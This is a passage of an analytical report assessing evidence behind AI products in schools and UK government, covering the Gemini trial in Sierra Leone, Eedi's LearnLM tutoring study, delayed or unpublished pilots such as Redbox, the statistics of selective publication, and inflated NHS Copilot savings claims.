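Still, 0.258 is a defensible headline figure. The Gemini classes started about 0.12 SD behind, and adjusting for that explains most of the difference between the two estimates. Adjusting for starting scores is normal practice, and the original plan named that analysis as the primary one. The omission is a problem, though, because someone who reads only the main text will think the result is firmer than it is.

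The results differed by grade. In grade 8, the Gemini classes gained about 0.35 SD. In grade 7, they ended up 0.078 SD behind the others, a small but statistically significant loss. This is weak evidence of harm, because only 16 grade 7 classes took part and the usual statistical methods tend to overstate certainty with so few classes. A ministry would still want to know about the loss before buying Gemini for grade 7, but it is reported only in an appendix.

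Google was more open about another unwelcome finding, stating plainly in the main text that pupils who began with stronger maths skills benefited more. A pupil who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD by the report's estimates, and a pupil who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD.

The mix of grades also changed before the trial. The plan registered in September 2025 in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) was for 81 classes, 44 of them in grade 7. The trial had 48 classes, 16 of them in grade 7. The team restricted Gemini to pupils aged 13 or over, so it left out classes with many younger children if the school could not move those children elsewhere.

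That is a good reason to remove classes, but most of those removed were in the grade where Gemini did badly. Averaging the two grade results by number of classes gives about 0.21 SD for the trial as it ran and about 0.12 SD for the mix in the original plan. The calculation is crude, since the missing classes might have done better than the ones that stayed, but it shows how much a product's age limit can affect the estimate.

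On 27 January 2026, seven weeks after data collection ended, Khawar and colleagues updated the public registration to 48 classes and uploaded the revised analysis plan. Fab AI says it finalised the plan before anyone had access to the final test results. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and registration is supposed to let them.

The revision tightened the analysis by promoting the estimate for all 1,637 pupils from a secondary analysis to a main one, but it relaxed the rule on pupils who dropped out. Under the original plan, in the AEA RCT Registry's *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)*, the team would emphasise Lee bounds if being in a Gemini class predicted whether a pupil stayed. Lee bounds recalculate an effect under the best and worst assumptions about who is missing. The revised plan requires them only if drop-out rates differ between the groups by more than 10 percentage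 points.

In the Gemini classes, 93.3% of pupils stayed, compared with 90.7% in the others. The report's analysis found this difference statistically significant, but the AEA RCT Registry (2026) entry lists "No" for whether attrition was correlated with treatment. In a rough worst-case calculation, removing the top-scoring 3% of pupils from the Gemini classes lowers the effect by about 0.07 SD, to 0.19. Drop-out alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but the original result was only just significant.

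Doing this calculation properly requires the pupils' scores. Both plans included a commitment to publish the analysis code. When the team marked the trial as complete in May 2026, the registry recorded no public data, no data available on request and no program files.

#### From 0.258 SD to "1.2 to 1.7 years"

Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* and gave the number of pupils as 1,763. That figure includes everyone who sat at least one test, about 340 more pupils than the headline estimate covers. Google's shorter version for the general public, also titled *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, says that pupils made gains equivalent to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress.

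The figure comes from dividing 0.258 by a benchmark for a normal year's progress in low- and middle-income countries, which works out at about 0.15 to 0.21 SD, not from observing pupils learn that much faster. Applying the same benchmark to the confidence interval gives a range of about six weeks to more than three years. The comparison classes' scores rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, and if pupils normally learn so little, a modest gain can look like years of schooling.

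David Evans, one of the two economists behind the benchmark, has since co-written a paper against comparing effects in this way. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators report raw effects. Here, that might be the number of extra questions a typical pupil got right, which a head teacher could picture.

Google also states in its public summary that pupils used the tool to build conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations. In the technical report, the figure is 91.4% of messages, so long conversations count for more. The category also covers skills as well as understanding. Google used another Gemini model to classify the messages.

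Even with perfect reporting, the trial would have tested Gemini as part of a package. The Gemini classes had devices, work in pairs, a set lesson structure and pre-planned prompts, and each school had a field monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical faults. Google acknowledges this and describes the intervention as an integrated approach that depends on teachers. Pupils used Gemini in timetabled lessons because their teachers had agreed to teach that way. This probably explains why 69% of them reached the requested 12 hours of use, which surprised Google because take-up of voluntary tools is often about 5%.

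A ministry with little money might get some of the same gain from structured lessons and pair work with printed worksheets. The trial can't rule that out, because its comparison classes had none of these. An evaluator working for the ministry would have had a good reason to add a third group to test this, while Google had much less reason to pay for one.

### Eedi's AI tutor

Eedi runs an online maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use. When a pupil gets the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offers help and then repeats the question. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested three kinds of help with 165 pupils in five schools: a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, and a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted each message for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace. They published the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support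 students* (2025).

| Share of pupils answering correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat a written hint on the first two measures. The claim that attracted attention is based on the last row, where pupils with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with a human tutor alone (95% interval: −1.4 to +12.4). The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, equivalent to a p-value of roughly 0.13 in a conventional test. This is promising but tentative evidence from a small trial, and the paper's description of it as "a clear advantage" is too strong.

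The trial also did not test LearnLM without a human tutor in charge, so the comparison does not show what a school would get from an unsupervised version. Tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, most often because it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. The paper reports only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts and no harmful content, but pupils might find the model more annoying without supervision. Supervision means paying for tutors. The researchers thought that tutors could handle more pupils at once with LearnLM, but the design did not let them measure this properly.

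Eedi's platform delivered the lessons, assigned the help and recorded the outcomes. It randomised each tutoring session, so the same pupil could have a human tutor one day and LearnLM the next. Running everything on the platform made the trial quick and cheap, but it also meant there was no outside test. The main measure of lasting learning was a single multiple-choice question at the start of the next unit, and nobody knows whether pupils would have done better in an end-of-term exam. The paper acknowledges this limitation. It also describes its ethics review as independent, although the committee belonged to Google DeepMind.

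Eedi announced in a press release that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. In a later newsletter, *AI in education 7*, it called the trial "a small first study" and said it was not definitive proof that AI tutoring works. That description is fair, and it was equally true when Eedi issued the press release. Another study, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, found AI maths tutoring fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. It didn't test Eedi's system, so the two findings can both be right.

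Eedi and Google DeepMind designed their second trial to fix several of these weaknesses. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools. The primary outcome, registered in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), is the change in pupils' scores on Star Maths, a standardised test from another company. Two of the four groups have an AI tutor, and a third has human tutors. In one of the AI groups, the tutor has access to the pupil's past performance and misconceptions.

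As of early December 2026, the second trial's results do not appear to be public. The 12 weeks of teaching should have ended by the summer, but analysis normally takes a few months, so there's no reason yet to suspect that anyone is withholding the results. Because the trial's registration is public, people can notice if the results never appear and, if they do, check whether Star Maths is still the primary outcome.

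### What vendors contribute

Most criticisms of the Sierra Leone trial rest on documents that Google, Fab AI and the registry made public. Google published the weaker estimate, the grade 7 loss and the drop-out figures, though in an appendix. It also disclosed that it had dropped a planned analysis of separate maths topics because the test had too few questions on each. Buyers rarely get this much detail about a pilot from anyone.

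Independence doesn't guarantee a good design, either. The Government Digital Service did not sell Copilot licences, but its trial had no comparison group and relied on users' guesses about time saved. A ministry should usually prefer a vendor's trial to that kind of evidence if the vendor's trial is registered and randomised and an outside firm marks the tests.

Vendors can also do things that outside researchers can't easily arrange. Eedi controlled the software, so it could make a new random assignment each time a pupil needed help. Google logged more than 113,000 messages between pupils and Gemini, which let it study how pupils used the tool as well as whether they learned. Google also published the Sierra Leone results about five months after data collection ended. Speed matters because schools may be using a different model by the time a slower evaluation comes out. Even in this short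 trial, Google replaced the model after six weeks.

Without vendors, there would be less evidence. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in schools in its November review, up from 20 in March. That is fast growth, but from a very low base given how many tools schools already use. Excluding vendors from research would leave many products without any trial, and schools would probably buy some of them anyway.

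The stronger reason for caution is that vendors choose the questions. A company has good reasons to compare its product with ordinary lessons, but few reasons to compare it with a rival's product or a cheaper alternative. It can also choose which product to test and where. Registration and honest statistics don't correct for these choices, so a funder with no stake in the results has to pay for the other comparisons.

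Some of those studies are planned. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, has commissioned the research company Verian to test Gemini's Guided Learning with Year 9 pupils in up to 51 schools, with the research planned for spring and summer 2027. This will be an outside test of the same feature, but it concerns homework in England, so a different result wouldn't show that the Sierra Leone estimate was wrong. *Bridging the Gap*, from the research network J-PAL, lists a larger trial of Eedi's platform with about 5,900 pupils in the 2026–27 school year, which will again use Star Maths.

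Until results from those trials are available, buyers should probably discount each vendor's figure according to how the study was run. The factor of 1.7 is an average across older programmes, and part of the gap may come from withheld studies and in-house tests. Dividing by 1.7 would reduce the Sierra Leone result from 0.258 SD to 0.15, but Google registered that trial before it began and used an outside firm's test, so the discount should probably be smaller. An unregistered pilot with only the vendor's own usage figures may call for a larger discount.

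Google describes the Sierra Leone trial as the first in a series of registered trials in several countries, and says it will publish a short report on each. If it publishes them all, including any that find Gemini makes no difference, buyers will have much stronger evidence than a single trial can provide. Buyers will be able to check the registry for missing trials if Google publishes only the successes.

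## Pilots that end without a published result

Most government AI pilots, unlike Google's trial in Sierra Leone, have no entry in a public registry. A department can end one quietly, and outsiders may never learn that it took place.

### The dropped welfare prototypes

In January 2025 the Guardian revealed that the Department for Work and Pensions had dropped several AI projects. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) put the number of shelved prototypes at half a dozen or more. They included tools to improve staff training, jobcentres and communications, and to speed up disability payments. The department had presented two of them as examples of AI's potential just the previous November. It did not explain why it had dropped each one.

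Dropping a prototype is often the right decision, because prototypes are a cheap way to find out whether an idea deserves more money. A department that kept all of them would probably be ignoring what it learned. Some of these tools may have had only a technical test, which would have produced no estimate of their effect to publish.

Even so, another agency with the same idea would want to know why this one stopped. A newer model might help if the software made too many errors, but it would fail too if the problem was connecting to a decades-old payment system. A page on each prototype would be enough to explain why it stopped, and Amsterdam gave its councillors much more than that about its failed welfare model.

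Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in 2025 that the British government had no systematic way to collect what it learned from AI pilots. Since then the government has updated its guidance on evaluating AI, and several departments have published evaluations. The guidance and evaluations help officials who want to design a pilot or who already know which report to look for, but they don't help anyone find the pilots that ended without a report.

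Nobody can calculate what share of pilots went unpublished without a list of all the pilots that departments started. The count of six or more failed welfare prototypes is a minimum, and it covers only one department.

### The Redbox trial

The Department for Business and Trade did publish an evaluation of Redbox, its in-house AI tool, but only after a long wait. Staff could use Redbox to summarise documents they uploaded and ask questions about them. In July 2024, before the trials, the department's *Generative AI in government* (2024) set out the question well, asking whether the tool could produce the specialised summaries civil servants need as accurately as people do, and faster. The department called accuracy and speed the key metrics and planned to test them with a small group of invited users.

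Fifteen people then used Redbox for three months, including staff from the offices of the department's top official and its chief scientific adviser. Laing described the results in a post that November but gave no figures for accuracy or speed. The post quoted a policy adviser who found Redbox "certainly time saving" and said it had brought out themes they might have missed. Laing also warned against assuming that AI would save time everywhere, and promised that the team would "report back soon".

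The main trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025. By February it had about 200 participants, of whom around 50 used Redbox on a given day. *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) described the department's evaluation plan. Users would answer a survey before and after they got access, and keep a diary for a week. The evaluators would then compare Redbox with Microsoft's Copilot, partly by studying staff who had both.

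The plan's first survey would provide a baseline, which the department's Copilot evaluation lacked, and Copilot was a realistic comparison because the department could buy it instead of building its own tool. But the plan included no group without an AI tool, and the diaries would record users' own estimates of time saved. It also included no blind marking of Redbox's summaries, so the evaluators would have had to judge accuracy, one of the two original metrics, mainly from what users noticed.

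The 53-page Department for Business and Trade evaluation, which covers the tool's benefits and challenges and staff attitudes to AI, came out on 28 September 2026. The product had changed a great deal by then. The central government team that wrote the original Redbox had retired its version in December 2025. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explained in February 2026 that the department had kept its own version and renamed it DBT Assist. Staff now chose from tools for particular jobs, such as checking a submission to a minister before sending it, instead of starting with a blank chat box.

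The department had continued with the tool for well over a year before outsiders could read the evaluation. Senior officials may have seen the results much earlier, in which case the delay did not affect their own decision. But other departments were building similar assistants and could have used the evidence.

Dennen and Chernbumroong presented the project as a model for those departments to copy nearly eight months before the evaluation appeared. They advised readers to "measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains", but in the same post they quoted a policy adviser's claim that the submissions checker was "ultimately saving valuable time" and gave no measurement to support it.

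### Why results come out late

Some delay is normal. Evaluators have to clean the data, interview people, write up the findings and get approval to publish. The Copilot trials give an idea of how long this takes:

| Pilot | Ended | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Government Digital Service | December 2024 | June 2025 | 5–6 months |
| Copilot, Department for Business and Trade | December 2024 | August 2025 | 7–8 months |
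| Copilot, Department for Work and Pensions | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Redbox, Department for Business and Trade | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 months |

The first row comes from *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, in the trade magazine IDM. The two pilots at the Department for Business and Trade are the most useful to compare, because the same team evaluated both and used diaries each time. The Copilot pilot had 1,000 licences, about five times as many users as Redbox, but its results took less than half as long to appear. The size of the trial and the choice of methods therefore don't explain Redbox's longer wait.

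The planned comparison between Redbox and Copilot might explain part of the delay, since the team had to finish the Copilot work first. But the Copilot evaluation was public more than a year before the Redbox one. The team had also promised a cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to do for software that developers are still changing. The July 2026 reorganisation may have delayed publication too, but the trial had ended more than fifteen months earlier.

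There are less innocent possibilities. The department had built the tool itself, and officials acknowledged in its public transparency record "a desire in senior leadership to adopt this innovation". A disappointing evaluation would have been awkward for people who had decided to continue with the tool. A middling one might have been delayed without anyone wanting to hide it, because nobody has much reason to push to publish a report that the tool helped some people a bit, whereas a press office has a reason to publicise a success.

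A single case can't show which of these explanations is right. A researcher with data on enough pilots could test whether unfavourable evaluations take longer to publish than favourable ones. That would be easier if departments announced a publication date at the start, because no one can tell whether a report promised "soon" is late.

Suppose departments publish favourable evaluations six months after a pilot ends and all the others after eighteen. Someone deciding on a purchase at twelve months will have read only the favourable ones, but a researcher who checks the record a year later will find nothing missing.

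### What algorithmic transparency records contain

British government bodies publish algorithmic transparency records, which are standard forms describing an algorithmic tool and how an organisation uses it. These records are one of the few places where an outsider can learn that a pilot exists. *DBT: Redbox*, the Department for Business and Trade's record for Redbox, has about 50 headings, which cover who is responsible for the tool, which companies supplied staff, how the software works, what data it uses, which alternatives the department considered, how people check the output, and what could go wrong.

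None of the headings is for trial results. The closest is "model performance", where officials mostly gave published test scores for Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that Redbox used. It scored 79% on a general reasoning test and 92.3% on school maths problems. Those scores are weak evidence of whether Redbox could summarise a trade negotiation paper without mistakes. The officials also described their own testing and their monitoring of user feedback, but did not report how often Redbox got things wrong.

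The form does, however, have a heading for benefits. The department listed "improved efficiency" there as something Redbox provides, although the same entry describes the trial as a way to find out whether the tool met the department's needs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT - Redbox*, the record for the central government version, says the tool helps people do tasks that "may seem unmanageable when performed manually". A form that asks sponsors for a tool's benefits but not its results will tend to collect favourable claims. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check had a similar gap.

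The Redbox record was also out of date when the department published it on 16 October 2025, more than six months after the trial. It still listed the tool as a pilot and gave user numbers from February. Officials wrote that the service would continue through April and that senior leaders might then approve further development, but they didn't report what the leaders had decided.

Even this record had some value. Readers could learn from it that the evaluators had surveyed users, collected diaries and planned interviews, and that they would write a report with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Anyone who read it in October 2025 knew an evaluation was due and could ask for it. If the form had included a planned publication date and a space for the result, readers could also have seen that the report was late.

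### How missing results change the apparent success rate

Suppose departments run 100 pilots, and 30 of the tools really work. Each evaluation has a 60% chance of detecting a benefit if the tool works, and a 5% chance of wrongly finding one if it doesn't. On average, the evaluations will produce:

correct favourable results = 30 × 0.60 = 18

false favourable results = 70 × 0.05 = 3.5

all favourable results = 18 + 3.5 = 21.5

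The other 78.5 pilots find no benefit. If departments publish all the favourable results and a fifth of the rest, the public sees 21.5 favourable results and 15.7 others. The favourable share of the published record is then:

21.5 ÷ (21.5 + 15.7) = 58%

A reader would conclude that most AI tools succeed in government, when fewer than a third of them work. The distortion depends heavily on how many of the other results come out:

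| Share of other results published | Favourable share of published results |
|---|---|
| All | 22% |
| Half | 35% |
| One-fifth | 58% |
| One-tenth | 73% |
| None | 100% |

Nobody knows how many pilots went unpublished, so a reader can't tell which row applies and therefore can't work backwards to the true figure.

Each favourable result is just as reliable whether or not departments publish the others. In this example, 18 of the 21.5 favourable results are correct, or 84%, either way. But withholding the other results misleads anyone who uses the published record to judge how likely the next tool is to work, or how much to spend before testing it. The unpublished results also include those for 12 tools that work but whose evaluations missed the benefit. If several departments had tested the same tool, an analyst could combine their results and might detect a benefit that each pilot was too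 small to find.

Small pilots also make favourable results less reliable. If each evaluation has only a 20% chance of detecting a tool that works, the 100 pilots produce 6 correct favourable results and the same 3.5 false ones, so 37% of the favourable results are wrong.

A weak design can do even more damage. The 5% figure assumes that chance is the only source of false results, but a before-and-after study with no comparison group has other sources too. If that design makes 30% of the tools that don't work appear to succeed, the pilots produce 21 false successes alongside the 18 real ones. More than half of the favourable results are then wrong, even if departments publish all 100 reports.

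### How missing results exaggerate the effect

Selective publication also exaggerates the benefits of tools that work. Suppose a tool improves an outcome by 0.1 SD, and many departments test it in pilots with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.1 SD. The pilots' estimates will form a bell curve centred on 0.1 SD, with some too high and some too low.

By the usual rule, a pilot finds a statistically significant benefit if its estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means above 0.196 SD. An estimate equal to the true effect of 0.1 SD would fail this test. To pass, an estimate has to be more than 1.96 times the true effect. If departments publish only the pilots that pass, every published estimate is too high.

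The formula for the average of a bell curve above a cut-off, known as a truncated normal distribution, shows by how much:

average published estimate = μ + σ × φ(*a*) ÷ (1 − Φ(*a*))

Here μ is the true effect and σ is the standard error. The letter *a* is the distance from the true effect up to the cut-off, measured in standard errors:

*a* = (1.96σ − μ) ÷ σ = (0.196 − 0.1) ÷ 0.1 = 0.96

φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(*a*) is the area under the curve beyond it, which is the chance that a pilot passes. The formula works because of a convenient property of the bell curve. To find the average position of the estimates beyond *a*, one adds up each position *z* multiplied by the curve's height there, φ(*z*), and divides by the area. The slope of the curve at any point is −*z*φ(*z*), so adding up *z*φ(*z*) from *a* outwards gives the total drop in height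 from *a* to the far end of the curve. The height at the far end is zero, so the drop is simply φ(*a*).

In the example, φ(0.96) is 0.252 and the area beyond 0.96 is 0.169. Their ratio is 1.49, so the average published estimate is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.49, or about 0.25 SD. That is two and a half times the true effect, even though every pilot team reported its own result honestly. The earlier example of a developer who publishes the better half of its trials used the same formula with a lower cut-off, *a* = 0.

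Larger pilots reduce the exaggeration because they don't need as much luck to pass. For a trial that randomly divides people into two equal groups, the standard error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of people. With a true effect of 0.1 SD:

| People in the pilot | Standard error (SD) | Chance of a significant benefit | Average significant estimate (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 7% | 0.48 |
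| 400 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.14 |
| 4,400 | 0.03 | 92% | 0.11 |

Redbox had about 200 trial users. If the department had randomly given half of them the tool, the standard error of the estimated effect would have been about 0.14 SD. With a true effect of 0.1 SD, the chance of a statistically significant benefit would have been about 11%, and the significant estimates would have averaged about 0.34 SD. Trials that randomise whole schools or clinics usually need even more people, because people in the same school or clinic tend to have similar results.

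Running more pilots of the same size doesn't correct the error if departments apply the same filter to all of them. Ten published pilots of 400 people, with an average effect of 0.25 SD, would look like strong confirmation that the effect is 0.25. The pilots that missed the cut-off have an average estimate of about 0.07 SD, so publishing a fifth of them would help, but the published average would still be 0.16. If departments published the other four-fifths too, the average would fall to the true 0.10 without any new pilots.

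## How a pilot figure becomes a national saving

In October 2025 the British government announced the results of an NHS trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which civil servants had tried a year earlier. According to the announcement, *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, more than 30,000 workers in 90 organisations took part. The government said the tool could save staff an average of 43 minutes a day, or five weeks a year, and that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month. NHS England repeated the 43-minute figure in June 2026, when it announced Copilot for 505,000 staff in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*.

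Most readers would take 43 minutes to be the average saving across 30,000 people, but it probably isn't.

### The source of the 43 minutes

Neither announcement explained the method behind the figure. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* reported that participants had estimated their own savings. When NHS England announced the roll-out, Constantin noted that the method was still unpublished.

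A freedom of information request revealed more details, which the magazine Private Eye reported and Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* summarised. By this account, the consultancy Accenture wrote a report on the trial, and the 43 minutes came from 86 case studies (the report elsewhere gives the number of cases as 69). The participating organisations had nominated these cases as successes. Accenture also sells Copilot implementation to the British government, so it stood to gain from a large roll-out.

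Office Watch treats each case study as one person, which would make them fewer than 0.3% of the participants, but a case study might describe a whole team. How the cases were chosen matters more than their number, because even 5,000 nominated successes would be weak evidence about the typical user.

The same report also reportedly gives two lower figures, 33 minutes a day and 4 hours a month (about 12 minutes per working day). Office Watch calls 12 minutes the real number, partly because a randomised trial at HMRC, the British tax authority, found a similar saving of about an hour a week. The match proves little, since tax officials and hospital staff do different work. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether the 4 hours is an average for all users, a cautious planning assumption or the saving on a single task.

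### Checking the 400,000 hours

The government did not state how many users would save 400,000 hours a month. It mentioned 100,000 users only as the basis for a separate estimate that Copilot could save millions of pounds a month. The number of users makes a great deal of difference, as this table shows for a month of 20 working days:

| Users | Where the number comes from | Daily saving if the total is 400,000 hours | Monthly total if each user saves 43 minutes a day |
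|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | People in the trial | 40 minutes | 430,000 hours |
| 100,000 | The estimate of money saved | 12 minutes | 1.4 million hours |
| 505,000 | The 2026 roll-out | 2.4 minutes | 7.2 million hours |

With 30,000 users, the 400,000 hours roughly matches the 43 minutes, but 30,000 people had already taken part in the trial, so reaching that number would hardly be a "full roll-out". With 100,000 users, the total exactly matches the 4 hours a month in Accenture's report, which seems the better explanation. If so, the government published two incompatible savings per person in the same paragraph, one of them only implied by a total.

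The release also breaks down some of the hours by task, which suggests a third possibility. It lists 83,333 hours saved on meeting notes, 271,000 on summarising emails and 13,200 that it doesn't clearly explain, for a total of 367,533. The meetings figure is exactly a million meetings multiplied by five minutes. The emails figure is about 95 seconds for each of 10.3 million emails, regardless of length. But 10.3 million emails a month is only about one per working day for each of the 505,000 staff now getting Copilot, so it can't plausibly be the total for the whole NHS.

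By June 2026, NHS England was reporting that the trial had shown possible savings of "millions of hours of staff time per month", but it cited no new trial. Multiplying 505,000 people by either 43 minutes a day or 4 hours a month gives millions of hours, so the larger total could come entirely from the larger number of users. NHS England also claimed a saving of about two days per person per month, which matches 43 minutes a day.

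UC Today's *The NHS Just Published the Best AI Productivity Benchmarks of 2026* (2026) then multiplied two days by 500,000 users to get a million working days a month. The article concedes that the savings may be biased because users reported them, but calls the scale "difficult to dismiss". However, the scale comes from multiplying by 500,000, which enlarges any error in the two-day estimate by the same factor.

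Even the conversion of 43 minutes a day to five weeks a year is generous. For a 37.5-hour week, it is correct only if people save that time on all 260 weekdays, with no holidays. The Government Digital Service converted 26 minutes a day to 13 days a year, which implies about 225 working days. On that basis, the NHS figure would be 4.3 weeks.

### From one user's minutes to a national total

Anyone who turns a pilot result into a national saving is multiplying several numbers together:

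useful hours = licences × share of people who use the tool × time saved per user × share of that time put to good use

A headline total usually sets both shares at 100%. The next table starts with the NHS headline and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes:

| Assumption | Useful hours a month |
|---|---|
| All 505,000 people save 43 minutes a day | 7.2 million |
| 80% of them use the tool | 5.8 million |
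| Each user saves 12 minutes | 1.6 million |
| Half of the saved time goes into useful work | 0.8 million |

These alternatives are only illustrative. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot in a given month of the cross-government trial, 12 minutes is the lower figure from Accenture's report, and the one-half figure is a guess. None is especially pessimistic, but together they reduce the total by almost nine-tenths.

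Applying a pilot's average to all staff assumes that everyone else will use the tool as much, and gain as much, as the volunteers who supplied the figure. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* does this with the cross-government trial, describing the savings as equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. That number applies the self-reported 26 minutes to all 20,000 licence holders. Counting only survey respondents would give about 400. In the NHS roll-out, each trust gets licences according to its headcount, typically starting at around 2,000, so many will go to people whose jobs are quite unlike those in the nominated case studies.

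**Saved time to output.** A minute saved on an email helps the public only if someone does something useful with that minute. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, describes social workers who hoped that AI transcription would give them more time for relationships with clients. Some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead, which could increase output or wear people out until they left. The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* notes that people also use AI for extras that would have taken hours by hand but add little to the value of their work. The same problem appeared in the Business and Trade diaries.

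The Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, recommends that services decide before launch what they want from the time AI scribes save, according to Patient Safety Learning's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026). They might choose fuller consultations, better records or extra capacity. An evaluator could then measure the chosen benefit.

Saving 43 minutes of a salaried person's day doesn't reduce the pay bill. About ten and a half people would have to save that much to free up one full-time post, and they may work in different hospitals. To turn the time into cash, an employer has to cut posts, leave vacancies unfilled, or reduce overtime and agency work. Otherwise the benefit is extra capacity, which may be worth having but doesn't free up money to spend elsewhere.

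NHS England seems to have expected only a small part of the time saved to go to patient care. Constantin reports an internal estimate that the roll-out could free the equivalent of 3,600 full-time roles for direct patient care. If all 505,000 people saved 43 minutes, the total would be about 48,000 roles. The internal estimate may be lower because many licence holders don't treat patients, or because planners expected most of the time to go elsewhere.

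Projecting an annual saving from a short trial assumes that the benefit lasts and the price stays the same. Users may get better with practice, and newer models may save more time. But users may also lose interest once the novelty and extra support have gone. Parker found that researchers rarely follow up after a pilot ends, so there is little evidence on whether the benefit more often grows or fades.

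### The £45 billion estimate

Britain's best-known national savings estimate is much larger than any pilot could support. In January 2025 the government estimated that digital reform could bring savings and productivity gains of £45 billion a year across the public sector. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it "a £45bn jackpot", according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*.

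Microsoft's article splits the estimate into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. The estimate came out before any results from the Copilot or coding trials, so those trials can't be its source, but ministers have since cited them to support it.

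Public bodies spend over £26 billion a year on digital technology, so cheaper software alone could not save £45 billion. Most of the saving would have to come from staff time. At an illustrative cost of £50,000 a year per post, £36 billion is the cost of 720,000 posts. Fudzilla reported that Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told MPs the target would be very difficult to reach without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or cuts to capital spending.

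The Treasury has been more cautious than the word "jackpot" suggests. When an MP asked why the 2025 Spending Review had left out the £45 billion, the Treasury minister replied that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" (Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*). The review required all departments to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. This target is a better basis for a budget because someone can check whether each department has met it.

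In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, listed the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as an example of hype in *Rewiring the state* (2026). It argued that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and show them that optimism is rewarded more than honesty. In its October response, the government said its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital transformation spending, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). Without those figures, nobody can work out how much of any saving would be left after paying for the technology.

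#### Coding assistants

Technology minister Kanishka Narayan mentioned the jackpot again in September 2025, when the government released the results of its coding assistant trial. More than 1,000 technical staff across 50 public bodies tried GitHub Copilot or Google's Gemini Code Assist and reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day, or 28 working days a year. As in the earlier Copilot trial, these were users' own estimates.

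Some other answers seem inconsistent with the 56 minutes, which is about an eighth of a working day. According to Civil Service World, 65% of participants said they completed tasks faster, but only 39% believed their productivity would fall if they lost the tools. Perhaps many expected to make up the time in other ways, or didn't think the time saved had led to more finished work.

Suppose the 56 minutes is right, and that all of the nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals in the public sector save that much. This is a very generous assumption, because many of them don't write code. The time saved would be equivalent to about 12,400 posts. If each post costs a round £70,000 a year, that time is worth about £0.9 billion, or 2% of the £45 billion. Coding assistants could still be an excellent purchase, but the Treasury could learn almost nothing from their success about the other 98%.

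### The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Measuring up*, a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims about AI and public-sector productivity. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reported that they found "recurring weaknesses" in the evidence. Most studies measure time or cost but not the quality of the service. Many savings estimates leave out the lifetime cost of the technology and what else the money could have bought. Favourable findings get the headlines, and AI companies influence which questions are studied and how the answers are presented.

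The briefing also criticises a method that needs no pilot, in which researchers split jobs into tasks and ask an AI model which tasks AI could do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* describes the institute's objection that this is circular, because the model is judging its own abilities. The method also doesn't measure whether people save time on those tasks at work, which a pilot could do. Deshmukh and Davies warn that civil servants now have tools that automate such estimates, which could spread one study's mistakes across many departments.

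The institute recommends that researchers publish ranges, check self-reported savings against observed work and track outcomes such as error rates. The NHS could have followed the first recommendation without more research by reporting a saving of "between 12 and 43 minutes a day, from users' own estimates". That would have given buyers a much better idea of what the NHS knew, though even 12 minutes might be too high for staff outside the trial.

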